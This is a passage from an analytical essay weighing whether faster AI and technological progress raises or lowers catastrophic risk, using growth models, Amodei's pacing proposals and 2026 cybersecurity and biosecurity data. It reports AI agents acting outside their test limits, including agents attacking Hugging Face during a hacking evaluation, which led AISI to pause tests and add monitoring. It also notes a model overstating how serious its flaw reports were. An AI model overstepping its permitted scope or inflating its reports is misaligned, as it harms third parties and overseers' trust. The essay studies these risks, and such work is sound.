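cumulative risk = sum, over all levels of technology, of (hazard rate × years spent at that level)

and the chance of surviving for good is e^(−cumulative risk). Faster progress reduces the number of years at every level. It also brings more dangerous technology closer, but in this model society will reach that technology anyway.

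Acceleration therefore can't make a catastrophe more likely in the long run. If later technology makes the world safe quickly enough, the hazard summed over all future years is finite, and faster progress reduces it. If the world never becomes safe enough, a catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed. Stopping progress is the worst choice, because the hazard rate then stays at its current level forever. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving is 37 per cent after 1,000 years and below 1 per cent after 5,000.

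People alive today may care more about when a catastrophe happens than whether it ever does. If the hazard is 0.1 per cent a year now, and the next level of technology brings 20 years at 5 per cent, waiting 30 years before entering that period adds about 3 per cent to the cumulative risk but gives most people now living three more decades of relative safety. In conference slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum suspects in *leopold aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* that the argument fails if the peak of risk is high enough, as it might be with advanced AI. In the simple model the argument holds however high the peak is, because people have to cross it sooner or later, but it fails if waiting would lower the peak.

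### Why richer people might buy more safety

The simple model gives no reason to expect that the world will become safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner supply one by adding a planner who can give up some consumption to reduce the hazard. In their simulation,

consumption = A × x

hazard rate = constant × A × x²

where A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people keep. If x is 0.9, they give up a tenth of what they could consume for the sake of safety. The table shows what they can do when technology doubles, if x was 1 before.

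| Use of the new technology | Consumption | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| All for consumption (x stays at 1) | Doubles | Doubles |
| Some for each (x falls to 0.7) | Rises by 40% | Stays about the same |
| All for safety (x falls to 0.5) | Stays the same | Halves |

A poor society chooses the top row, because its people badly need the extra consumption. As they get richer, they value an extra dollar less and have more to lose, so they move down the table. The hazard rate therefore rises at first and later falls, even though each new technology is dangerous in itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this the "existential risk Kuznets curve". If people expect faster growth, they may also spend more on safety now, because they have a better future to protect.

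Whether this saves them depends on how quickly the benefit of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. In the earlier example of the farmer and the great-grandchild, doubling a person's income halved that benefit. If the same were true here, the hazard rate would fall so slowly that a catastrophe would still be certain eventually. The simulation assumes a reduction of about 65 per cent, which gives people a chance of surviving indefinitely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several economic studies to support a reduction of more than half.

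The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The hazard rate reaches 0.1 per cent a year around now, peaks about 25 years later and then declines. From today, the chance of lasting survival is about 65 per cent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner then let technology jump forward by ten years, which removes

0.1% × (e^0.2 − 1) / 0.02 ≈ 1.1%

from the cumulative risk and raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. That is worth having, but it is a modest reward for skipping ten years of danger.

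The later safety depends on people sacrificing an enormous share of their potential consumption. In the long run, technology in the simulation grows by 2 per cent a year but consumption by only 0.8 per cent, because people keep giving up a larger share of what they could consume. The share they keep halves about every 58 years. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risks in 2020, or roughly a ten-thousandth of 1 per cent of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the true sacrifice was much larger, since regulation also costs money and many safety measures have other purposes. Even so, people's priorities would have to change a great deal as they grew richer for wealth to protect them as it does in the model.

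Wealth protects people if an extra dollar loses value quickly as they get richer, but the same assumption weakens the case for taking risks to get rich, because it limits how well off money can make anyone. With the simulation's numbers, a person with four times the income at which life is barely worth living already has half of the greatest possible welfare. Such a person gains little from faster growth and could lose everything in a catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a model with a similar assumption, in which a planner tolerates very little risk of extinction no matter how much AI would speed up growth.

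*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) considers models in which societies increasingly prefer safety as they grow richer. It concludes that, other things being equal, safety may now deserve more attention than speeding up growth. This need not mean slowing science down, since governments could put their extra effort into something other than speeding it up.

### When speed itself is dangerous

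The main danger from AI may come when someone builds a new kind of system and discovers what it does. This is transition risk, which comes from introducing a technology and ends once the technology is established. The economist Charles Jones compares it to Russian roulette. A player who pulls the trigger three times faces the same risk whether he takes a minute or a year. If AI is like that, the speed of progress doesn't change the total risk, and the only way to avoid the risk is to stop building new kinds of systems.

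Speed could also make each pull of the trigger more dangerous. A company that releases a model every month has less time to test each one than a company that releases a model every year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this by letting the yearly hazard depend on the speed of progress raised to a power, which they call ζ (zeta). Without any change in policy, doubling the speed multiplies the risk over the same stretch of progress by

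2^(ζ − 1)

so the risk halves if ζ is 0, stays the same if ζ is 1, and doubles if ζ is 2.

A good safety policy can make speed less dangerous, because simultaneous experiments may share the same protection. A city that monitors its wastewater for new viruses can watch for leaks from ten laboratories about as cheaply as from one. But each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their model exaggerates the savings from shared protection, and they conclude that the effect of speed on transition risk is ambiguous.

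In December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) released a revised version with a more qualified conclusion. They now say that the speed of technological growth at which cumulative risk is lowest is "typically positive and may easily be high". According to a passage that 2PM quotes, faster growth increases transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experiments. In that case the safest speed may be limited, but it is above zero as long as there is any state risk. Smith's article goes well beyond this conclusion, which is weaker than the claim that faster growth is always safer.

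A simplified example, which is not Trammell and Aschenbrenner's own model, shows how the two risks combine. Let one unit of technology be a year's progress at the current speed, and let g be the speed as a multiple of today's. The risk for each unit of technology gained is

s/g + c·g

where s is the state risk and c the transition risk, both at the current speed. Going faster shrinks the s/g part, because each unit takes less time, and increases the c·g part, because people test and prepare less. The sum is smallest when the two parts are equal, which happens at

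g = √(s/c)

The table uses a state risk of 0.1 per cent and two values for the transition risk.

| Speed | Risk per unit if c = 0.4% | Risk per unit if c = 0.025% |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of today's | 0.50% | 0.41% |
| Half of today's | **0.40%** | 0.21% |
| Today's | 0.50% | 0.13% |
| Twice today's | 0.85% | **0.10%** |
| Four times today's | 1.63% | 0.13% |

The safest speed is half the current one if the transition risk is 0.4 per cent, and twice the current one if it is 0.025 per cent. A person who wants to slow down and one who wants to speed up could therefore accept the same formula and disagree only about the ratio of s to c. The formula assumes that ζ is 2 for the transition risk. If ζ were 1, as in Russian roulette, c would add the same amount of risk at any speed, and going as fast as possible would be safest.

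### What people think the ratio is

Nobody has measured this ratio, and guesses vary widely. Aschenbrenner posted an early draft of the theory, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2019. In the discussion below it, Trammell suggested in 2020 that the current risk might be 1 per cent per century, mostly from things that already existed, such as nuclear weapons, and that stopping all growth might lower it to 0.8 per cent. With s = 0.8 and c = 0.2, the formula gives a safest speed of twice the current one.

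Trammell was answering Issa Rice, who had started from Ord's estimate of about a 19 per cent chance of a man-made existential catastrophe within a century. Rice removed the risks that would disappear if growth stopped, above all AI, and was left with 0.3 to 4 per cent. These numbers imply that the safest speed is between about an eighth and a half of the current one. Rice called his analysis naive, and it probably overstates the danger of speed, because some of the risk he removed would come from living with future technologies rather than from introducing them. Trammell replied that Ord's figure depends mostly on developments later in the century, so it is a poor guide to the risk at the time. Both could be right, in which case the safest speed was high in 2020 and falls as powerful AI gets closer.

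*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates that delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by a year would reduce the risk from AI by about 1 per cent and increase the risk from natural disasters by 0.0001 per cent. It also uses Ord's estimate that nuclear war has a 1 in 1,000 chance per century of causing an existential catastrophe, or about 0.001 per cent a year. On these numbers, a delay is clearly safer. But the comparison does not include engineered pandemics, and the 1 per cent is a guess about technology that doesn't exist yet.

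Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation uses a state risk of 0.1 per cent a year, which is a hundred times the nuclear estimate. They chose it to match a figure Nicholas Stern used in 2007. If the true state risk were 0.001 per cent a year, the safest speed in the simplified example would be a fifth of today's, even with the lower transition risk.

### Whether wealth would buy the safety that people need

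Money can reduce a risk only if there is something effective to spend it on. The philosopher David Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's theory the best argument that today's danger is temporary, but he does not think it succeeds. According to a forum summary of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, he objects that the 2020 version of the theory ties risk to consumption, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology. For example, consuming less might reduce coal burning, but it would not erase the knowledge of how to make a dangerous virus.

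*Existential risk and growth deep dive 3* replies that ideas on paper do no direct damage. A civilisation could know how to build nuclear weapons and never build any. This argument is more convincing for technologies that need a huge factory than for those a small group could copy.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their later model avoids Thorstad's criticism, because the hazard in it depends on technology as well as consumption. But they still assume that people can always make the world safer by putting all the gains from new technology into safety (the bottom row of the table above). If that is false, no amount of wealth prevents a catastrophe unless consumption eventually falls to nothing. They consider such a collapse another way of destroying civilisation, so the speed of progress would then make no difference to survival. Climate change raises the same problem if adaptation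 reaches a hard limit, where no action would prevent intolerable harm.

Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, doubts that the people in charge would spend the right amount on safety even if they could. The 2020 theory treats the world as a single decision-maker who weighs consumption against danger, which he calls "assuming away approximately all of the problem". A country that makes the world safer pays the whole cost but gets only a small part of the benefit.

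Suppose a safety programme costs $1 billion and prevents $10 billion of expected harm worldwide, of which 5 per cent would fall on the country that pays. The country's benefit is $0.5 billion, which is less than the cost, so it refuses. If growth triples the value that people place on safety, the benefit rises to $1.5 billion and the country agrees to pay. Wealth can still help, but the protection arrives much later than it should.

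Wealth may not help when governments are afraid of each other. Shulman points out that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich they are, and that a world that chose its risks collectively would have no nuclear arsenals. Trammell and Aschenbrenner partly accept this in their 2024 paper. They write that a severe and lasting policy failure could cancel or even reverse the benefit of acceleration, and they call for more research on how badly governments regulate dangerous technology.

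The extra safety could also come too late. Rice noticed that in one of Aschenbrenner's graphs, faster growth raises the risk of extinction over the first hundred years and only lowers it afterwards. Alex Holness-Tofts, who helped with the research, replied that a different growth rate could shorten the timescale. But he agreed that if dangerous AI arrives within 50 to 100 years, the later benefits may never come. In the 2024 simulation, the planner spends nothing on safety for roughly the next 25 years, so the protection expected from growth won't exist yet if the most dangerous AI arrives before then.

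### Whether safety research needs time

Some safety work may take a certain number of years however much money it gets. In 2019, in the forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, Rice mentioned two arguments of this kind. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, had argued that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and gets less effort, so slower growth would give safety researchers time to catch up. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had argued that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people than work on safe AI. He also thought that extra computing power would help builders of unsafe AI more than builders of safe AI.

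If building a dangerous system takes ten years at the current speed and learning to control it takes eight, the safety research finishes two years before the system. Doubling the number of people working on each might cut the time to build the system to five years, but the safety research might still take seven because each experiment has to wait for the one before. The safety research would then finish two years after the system.

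Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a mathematical example of the same problem. Danger rises with technology, but safety measures improve with the calendar and can't be hurried. In their notation,

hazard rate = (1 + t)^k × (1 + t)^(−2)

where t is time and k measures how fast technology advances. With k at 0.5, the cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival about 14 per cent. With k at 1.5, the cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Faster progress is fatal here because safety doesn't speed up with it.

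Holness-Tofts replied to Dai by arguing that the resources spent on safety matter more than the time available. If people are poor and reckless, extra years may achieve nothing. This is a fair answer to someone who wants a delay but has no plan for using it.

### The case for pacing AI

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up (Amodei, 2026). He argued this even though he believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He mentions that his father died of a disease for which doctors found a cure a few years later.

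The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* gives Amodei's two reasons for pacing it. First, AI systems increasingly help build their successors, which could speed up progress further. Second, in July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face, although this was not part of their task. Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents with similar flaws could take over large numbers of computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

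He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a wider agreement including China. He did not ask companies to stop, but argued that "an extra year or two", if researchers used it well, could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong".

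By a rough estimate from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, two extra years at a hazard rate of 0.1 per cent would lower the 65 per cent chance of survival by about 0.13 percentage points. If Amodei is right that the extra time would greatly reduce the risk from AI, that benefit would easily outweigh the loss. The calculation leaves out people who would die while waiting for a cure. Many readers will find those deaths a stronger objection to delay than state risk.

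Part of Amodei's reasoning also supports past AI progress. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI can go wrong. Researchers could not have studied these models ten years ago, so they might have learned much less from a pause then than from one now.

In a second essay (November 2026), Amodei argues that the danger from AI depends on how carefully companies train and test their models, and on whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. His view contradicts the Russian roulette model, in which delay makes no difference. If care reduces the risk and takes time, the speed of progress matters.

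Most of the politicians who rejected a slowdown argued that their country had to win, not that speed makes society safer. President Trump said, "Whoever wins AI, wins," according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, and called fear of AI a "hoax". His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and protect American dominance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

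If one country slows its AI development and its rival doesn't, the most dangerous systems may arrive nearly as soon as before, and somebody else will control them. A small country that cuts its emissions alone has a similar problem, though it doesn't risk handing an enemy a decisive weapon. The New Indian Express adds that a limit on the pace of AI would be hard to check. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

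The rivalry, which Shulman thought the theory left out, also weakens the argument for acceleration. The theory depends on governments spending more on safety as AI becomes more powerful, but governments that believe the winner takes everything have a reason to spend less. Faster, Please! notes that Aschenbrenner himself has warned of extreme risks if countries race each other through a period of very fast AI progress.

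Others think Amodei asks for too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects researchers to need many years, rather than one or two, to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe. Since America's lead over China is much shorter than that, he wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would want the United States to resume development, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

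## Whether society's defences have kept pace with AI risks

If faster AI progress strengthens defences more quickly than it raises risk, society should have become better protected in 2026, when AI models improved very quickly. Testers measure how well AI can attack networks, and software companies count the flaws they repair. This gives enough data for a rough check in cybersecurity, but there is much less data in biology.

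### What it means to adapt to AI

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the ways of reducing AI risk much as climate researchers separate emissions cuts from adaptation. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests, or limiting who may use it, resembles cutting emissions because it affects which capabilities exist or how they spread. Societal adaptation takes the capabilities and their spread as given and reduces the harm they do.

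Society can reduce the harm from AI at several points. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into revealing their passwords. The company can keep its employees' names and addresses private, which makes the attack harder to attempt (avoidance). It can teach staff to recognise such emails and let very few of them open sensitive files, so that the attack fails (defence). It can also plant misleading documents among the real ones, so that a foreign buyer of the stolen files learns less from them (remedy).

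Bernardi and colleagues say society must repeatedly assess the risks, choose responses, carry them out and measure whether they work. They call the ability to do this "resilience", which is close to what climate researchers mean by adaptive capacity.

Some adaptation happens by itself. People became more careful around cars, but pedestrian deaths in Britain also fell because governments set speed limits and ran safety campaigns. Countries took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were well known. Bernardi and colleagues expect that adapting to AI will also need planning and money. They think rapid progress makes adaptation harder because new problems may arrive before institutions have dealt with the old ones. They want more adaptation, but they don't claim that faster AI progress produces it. They also worry that readers will take their paper as a reason to relax controls on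 the models themselves.

They do see one way progress could help. Defenders could use the most advanced models to find and fix weaknesses before similar models become widely available. AI companies tried this on a large scale in 2026.

### How fast AI has learned to attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates how long each of its hacking tasks would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. The length would nearly triple in a year at the earlier rate and grow almost sixfold at the later one.

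Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so the test could no longer measure the model's limits. Each of those tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. These measurements are rough, since most of the human times are estimates and nobody was defending the targets, but they clearly show that the models are improving.

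AISI therefore built harder tests. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to take control of the part of the network that held the company's research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 11 completed runs for one model and 12 for the other.

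The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months designing and building a cybersecurity test, and a model solved it the first time it was used, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the testers intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he also points out in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the simulated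 network may be more secure than many real ones.

### Finding flaws and repairing them

Defenders use the same models as attackers, and some get them early. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview before the public. Within weeks, these organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version using an older model. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft released more than 5,100 security fixes between January and mid-November, compared with about 100 a month in 2025.

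Progress has been slower for open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. The table compares the totals from Anthropic's search of such software in May with those Anthropic (2026) published in November. The May totals are taken from Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* and Anthropic's project update.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
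|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of patched flaws rose more than sixfold, and their share of the reported flaws doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, while the number of reported but unpatched flaws tripled. This growing backlog shows that AI has sped up finding flaws far more than fixing them. It doesn't by itself make the software more dangerous, because the flaws were there before anyone reported them. Anthropic says that human checking is the slowest step, and some maintainers have asked it to report flaws more slowly because they can't keep up.

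A harsher assessment by the security company VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counts only 217 fixed flaws, 15 more than in September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that VulnCheck counted entries marked as fixed on Anthropic's public list, whereas Anthropic's figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair. The larger number therefore seems the better measure, though both companies have commercial interests.

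VulnCheck's complaint about the quality of the reports is stronger. Maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and rated six as minor, with nine still to assess. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude called 91.5 per cent serious and maintainers 51.3 per cent. Exaggerated reports do some harm because they take up time that volunteers could spend repairing something else.

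A software fix protects people only after they install it. In October an Anthropic researcher reported a serious flaw in Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet. The developers released a fix in the middle of the month that changed four lines of code. Hackaday reported that Ubuntu and Red Hat, two major versions of Linux, were still vulnerable on 31 October. A security researcher counted about 2.1 million servers that might be exposed and saw signs that someone was already looking for them.

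Organisations were getting slower at repairs even before these models appeared. In the twelve months to October 2025, the median time to fully repair a flaw that attackers were known to be using rose from 32 to 43 days, according to Verizon's yearly study of data breaches. Organisations fully repaired only 26 per cent of such flaws, down from 38 per cent (Hive Security, 2026). Verizon also found that unrepaired flaws had overtaken stolen login details as the most common way for attackers to get in. Its researchers attribute that change more to organisations falling behind on repairs than to attackers' use of AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*. CIS's *Security Stagflation* reports that the median organisation had about 50 per cent more critical flaws to deal with than a year earlier. The NCSC now wants organisations to deal with flaws within hours.

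So far, attackers seem to use very few of the security flaws that researchers find. By November, about 200 of the roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026 were on the US government's list of flaws known to have been exploited. VulnCheck found that attackers had used two of the 442 flaws it credits Anthropic with finding. These figures are the most reassuring evidence for defenders, but they cover only attacks that somebody noticed. Overall, the 2026 data show that attackers and defenders both have much stronger tools, but not that defenders are pulling ahead.

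### How long the head start lasts

Early access helps only until attackers have a model that is about as good. For example, a program might have 100 hidden flaws, of which attackers' current tools can find 10. A new model can find 60, including those 10. If the developers get it first and repair 55 of the 60, attackers who later get it can find only five, and the program is safer than it was. If the developers repair only 20, attackers can find 40, and the program is more dangerous than before despite the repairs.

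To be no worse off, the developers must repair 50 flaws before the attackers catch up. That means about eight repairs a month if they have a six-month head start, or about 17 a month if they have three months.

Attackers can catch up by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Developers can't withdraw these models once people have copies, and users can often remove the safeguards cheaply. The research group Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average, while AISI put the lag at four to eight months. Both figures describe general ability, so the lag in hacking may be longer or shorter.

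Nearly seven months after Glasswing began, maintainers had patched 12 per cent of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. If attackers' lag is anywhere near the estimated three to eight months, they will have comparable models while most of those flaws are still open. This comparison is somewhat unfair to maintainers, because they received most of the reports after May and some are wrong. Still, the lag looks short for a process that depends on volunteers.

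Companies that repair their own software can work much faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used an AI model to patch over 2,100 flaws. This is the best evidence for the acceleration argument, because AI sped up fixing flaws as well as finding them. If repairs were this fast everywhere, a short head start might be enough for defenders.

However, the head start exists because companies hold back their strongest models. Anthropic wrote in May that it had not released models as capable as Mythos Preview to the public because no company had strong enough safeguards against misuse. In August it let more defenders use the successor, Mythos 5, to scan their code, but they receive the results without direct access to the model (The Next Web, *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds*, 2026). Glasswing therefore combines rapid progress with a deliberate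 delay in releasing it. If every company released its best model immediately, progress would reach people sooner, but defenders would lose their head start.

### Biology

In biology, there is no similar count of weaknesses found and repaired. Most of the evidence is about how much AI could help someone make a dangerous virus.

In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues asked 153 people with little laboratory experience to carry out tasks similar to the steps for producing a virus. One group could use AI models from mid-2025 and the other only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group and 7 per cent of the internet group completed the main steps, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences could also be due to chance.

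AISI found a much larger effect on planning. With AI, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write workable instructions for recreating a virus as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. These results are compatible, because a person can have good instructions but lack the practical skill to follow them. The trial is reassuring about mid-2025 models but is weak evidence about those of late 2026.

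Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that the screening software missed many of them. After a quick update, the software caught about 97 per cent of the redesigned versions most likely to work. But where screening is voluntary, a customer can look for a company that doesn't screen orders.

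Vaccines are harder to speed up. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, yet it took 326 days for a Covid vaccine to be authorised in Britain. Trials and manufacturing filled nearly all of that time, so even an AI that designed a vaccine instantly would have saved little time. CEPI, an international vaccine coalition, wants to cut the wait to 100 days. This will depend on preparing factories and trials in advance as well as on better AI.

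### A pause to improve safeguards

During 2026, AI agents at several organisations acted outside the limits of their tests, in some cases against real people or systems. AISI paused its most dangerous hacking tests after one such incident, which it reported in August. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists the changes AISI made before resuming: it restricted the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. AISI had resumed most of its work by the start of October, and it later ran Zero Energy with the internet switched off.

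This supports a limited version of Amodei's case for pacing AI. A delay of weeks was enough for AISI to add protection because it knew what it wanted to change. But only one institute paused its testing. A pause in training new models would have greater drawbacks, and researchers don't have a similar list of changes that would make a superintelligent system safe. Also, while tests are paused, nobody learns from them what the newest models can do.

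### Growth that creates the hazard

Schelling could recommend growth to poor countries because it protects them while barely changing their own weather. Bangladesh doubled its income between 1970 and 2007 without making its cyclones noticeably stronger. Faster AI progress is different because the same model can often both protect people and endanger them.

OpenAI, for example, used an unreleased model to search the core of Linux for flaws. The model produced 948 working ways for an ordinary user to take full control of a machine, at about $1,279 each. OpenAI is reporting the flaws so developers can fix them, but someone with the same model and budget could have kept them secret and exploited them.

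As with climate change, a richer society is probably safer at a given level of AI capability, because it can pay for engineers, backups and replacement equipment. But AI progress raises capability as well as income. If AI doubled economic growth from 2 to 4 per cent a year, then at Pielke's elasticity of −0.5, rising incomes would reduce the harm from a given hazard by about 2 per cent a year. AISI's February estimate implies that the length of attack AI can carry out grows almost sixfold in a year.

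The length of an attack doesn't measure harm, so these two rates aren't strictly comparable. But the gap between them is so wide that general prosperity is unlikely to provide protection in time, and the protection would have to come from using AI directly in defence. The acceleration argument therefore requires more than Schelling's did, because he could rely on people buying better houses and health care for their own reasons.

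Cheap solar power lets a country grow without adding as much to the hazard. The equivalent in AI would be a model that is good at repairing software but bad at attacking it. Such a model is difficult to build because both tasks start with finding the flaw. Controls on who can use a model are a partial substitute, but they limit the spread of AI and so resemble emissions cuts more than growth.

### Decades and months

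A poor country has decades to prepare for most of the warming that forecasters expect. At 2 per cent growth, incomes double in 35 years, soon enough to affect heat deaths in 2060. In April 2026, AISI reported the first model to complete its small, weakly defended network. Eight months later, in December, it reported two models that could take over Zero Energy. Few organisations can replace their computer systems or train a new security team in that time.

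Having a long time to prepare doesn't guarantee that a society will adapt. Burke, Zahid and their colleagues found that sensitivity to the climate had clearly fallen for only six of the 21 outcomes they studied. Much of Bangladesh's protection against cyclones was deliberate. The need for deliberate effort also applies to AI, as Bernardi and colleagues expect. A society with less time to adapt can rely less on protection that appears as a by-product of growth.

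AI might speed up some kinds of adaptation, as it has for firms repairing their own code. There has been no comparable speedup in building sea walls. But many defences still depend on people, such as volunteers who check repairs or hospital staff who have to schedule updates without interrupting care.

### Opponents who respond

Unlike cyclones, attackers look for the weakest point in a defence, and they can learn from the defenders' own work. When developers publish a software fix, an attacker can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't installed the fix. Publishing a fix can therefore protect the people who install it while putting others in more danger for a time.

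Hong, Ng and Xu's finding that people learn from repeated cyclones applies only partly to cyberattacks. An organisation can learn from attacks too, but the next attacker may switch methods precisely because the organisation has blocked the last one, so experience probably loses its value faster than it does against cyclones.

Governments can also deter opponents who respond to what they do, by prosecuting criminals or threatening other countries with retaliation. Bernardi and colleagues therefore include punishment among the ways of avoiding harm. Deterrence works less well if attackers are hard to identify, and it does not prevent accidents or stop an AI system from acting against its operators' wishes.

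### Protection for those with little money

Growth protects poor people from climate change only if some of it reaches them. Early access to AI has the same weakness, since it goes to large organisations first. Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing in June, after the initial 50 or so, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A small hospital or a town council is unlikely to be among them. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a $35 million fund for open-source security that Anthropic launched in August. The fund should help the volunteers who maintain open-source software, just as foreign donors helped to pay for Bangladesh's cyclone shelters.

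Unlike most climate protection, a software fix made in one place can protect people elsewhere at almost no extra cost. A fix to Firefox can protect users in Dhaka as well as Rotterdam, while a sea wall in Rotterdam protects only the area behind it. Poor countries benefit in a similar way from weather forecasts that use satellites they didn't pay for. Users still need a device that can run the new version. Hackaday reports that Microsoft has extended free updates for Windows 10 until October 2027, which keeps some older computers safe for longer. Poor people could benefit from AI defence without first becoming rich, if someone makes the fixes and gets the updates to them.

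### Harm that people cannot undo

Like carbon dioxide, an open-weight model is hard to take back once released, however rich people become. Waiting to see how bad the harm is may mean losing the chance to prevent it.

Harms from AI vary more in how long they last than harms from climate change do. A company can restore a damaged network from backups within days or weeks, whereas a drowned coastline may stay under water for thousands of years. But nobody can recall a new virus after it has spread, and people may not be able to regain control of AI systems much more capable than they are. Bernardi and colleagues warn that some AI risks could cause permanent damage even if they go unchecked only briefly. Remedies are useful after a power cut or the theft of a database, but where the damage could be permanent, society would have to rely on avoidance and defence, or on not building the system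 yet.

Too much caution can also do permanent harm to individuals. If a company delays a model and the danger proves small, it can release the model later, but that won't help someone who died waiting for a treatment. Nor would reversing an expensive climate policy help a child who died of malaria because the policy held back a poor country's growth. The choice therefore depends on how likely and how large the losses are on each side. Economists can estimate the losses from most climate damage using past heatwaves and storms, but there is no such record for the worst AI outcomes.
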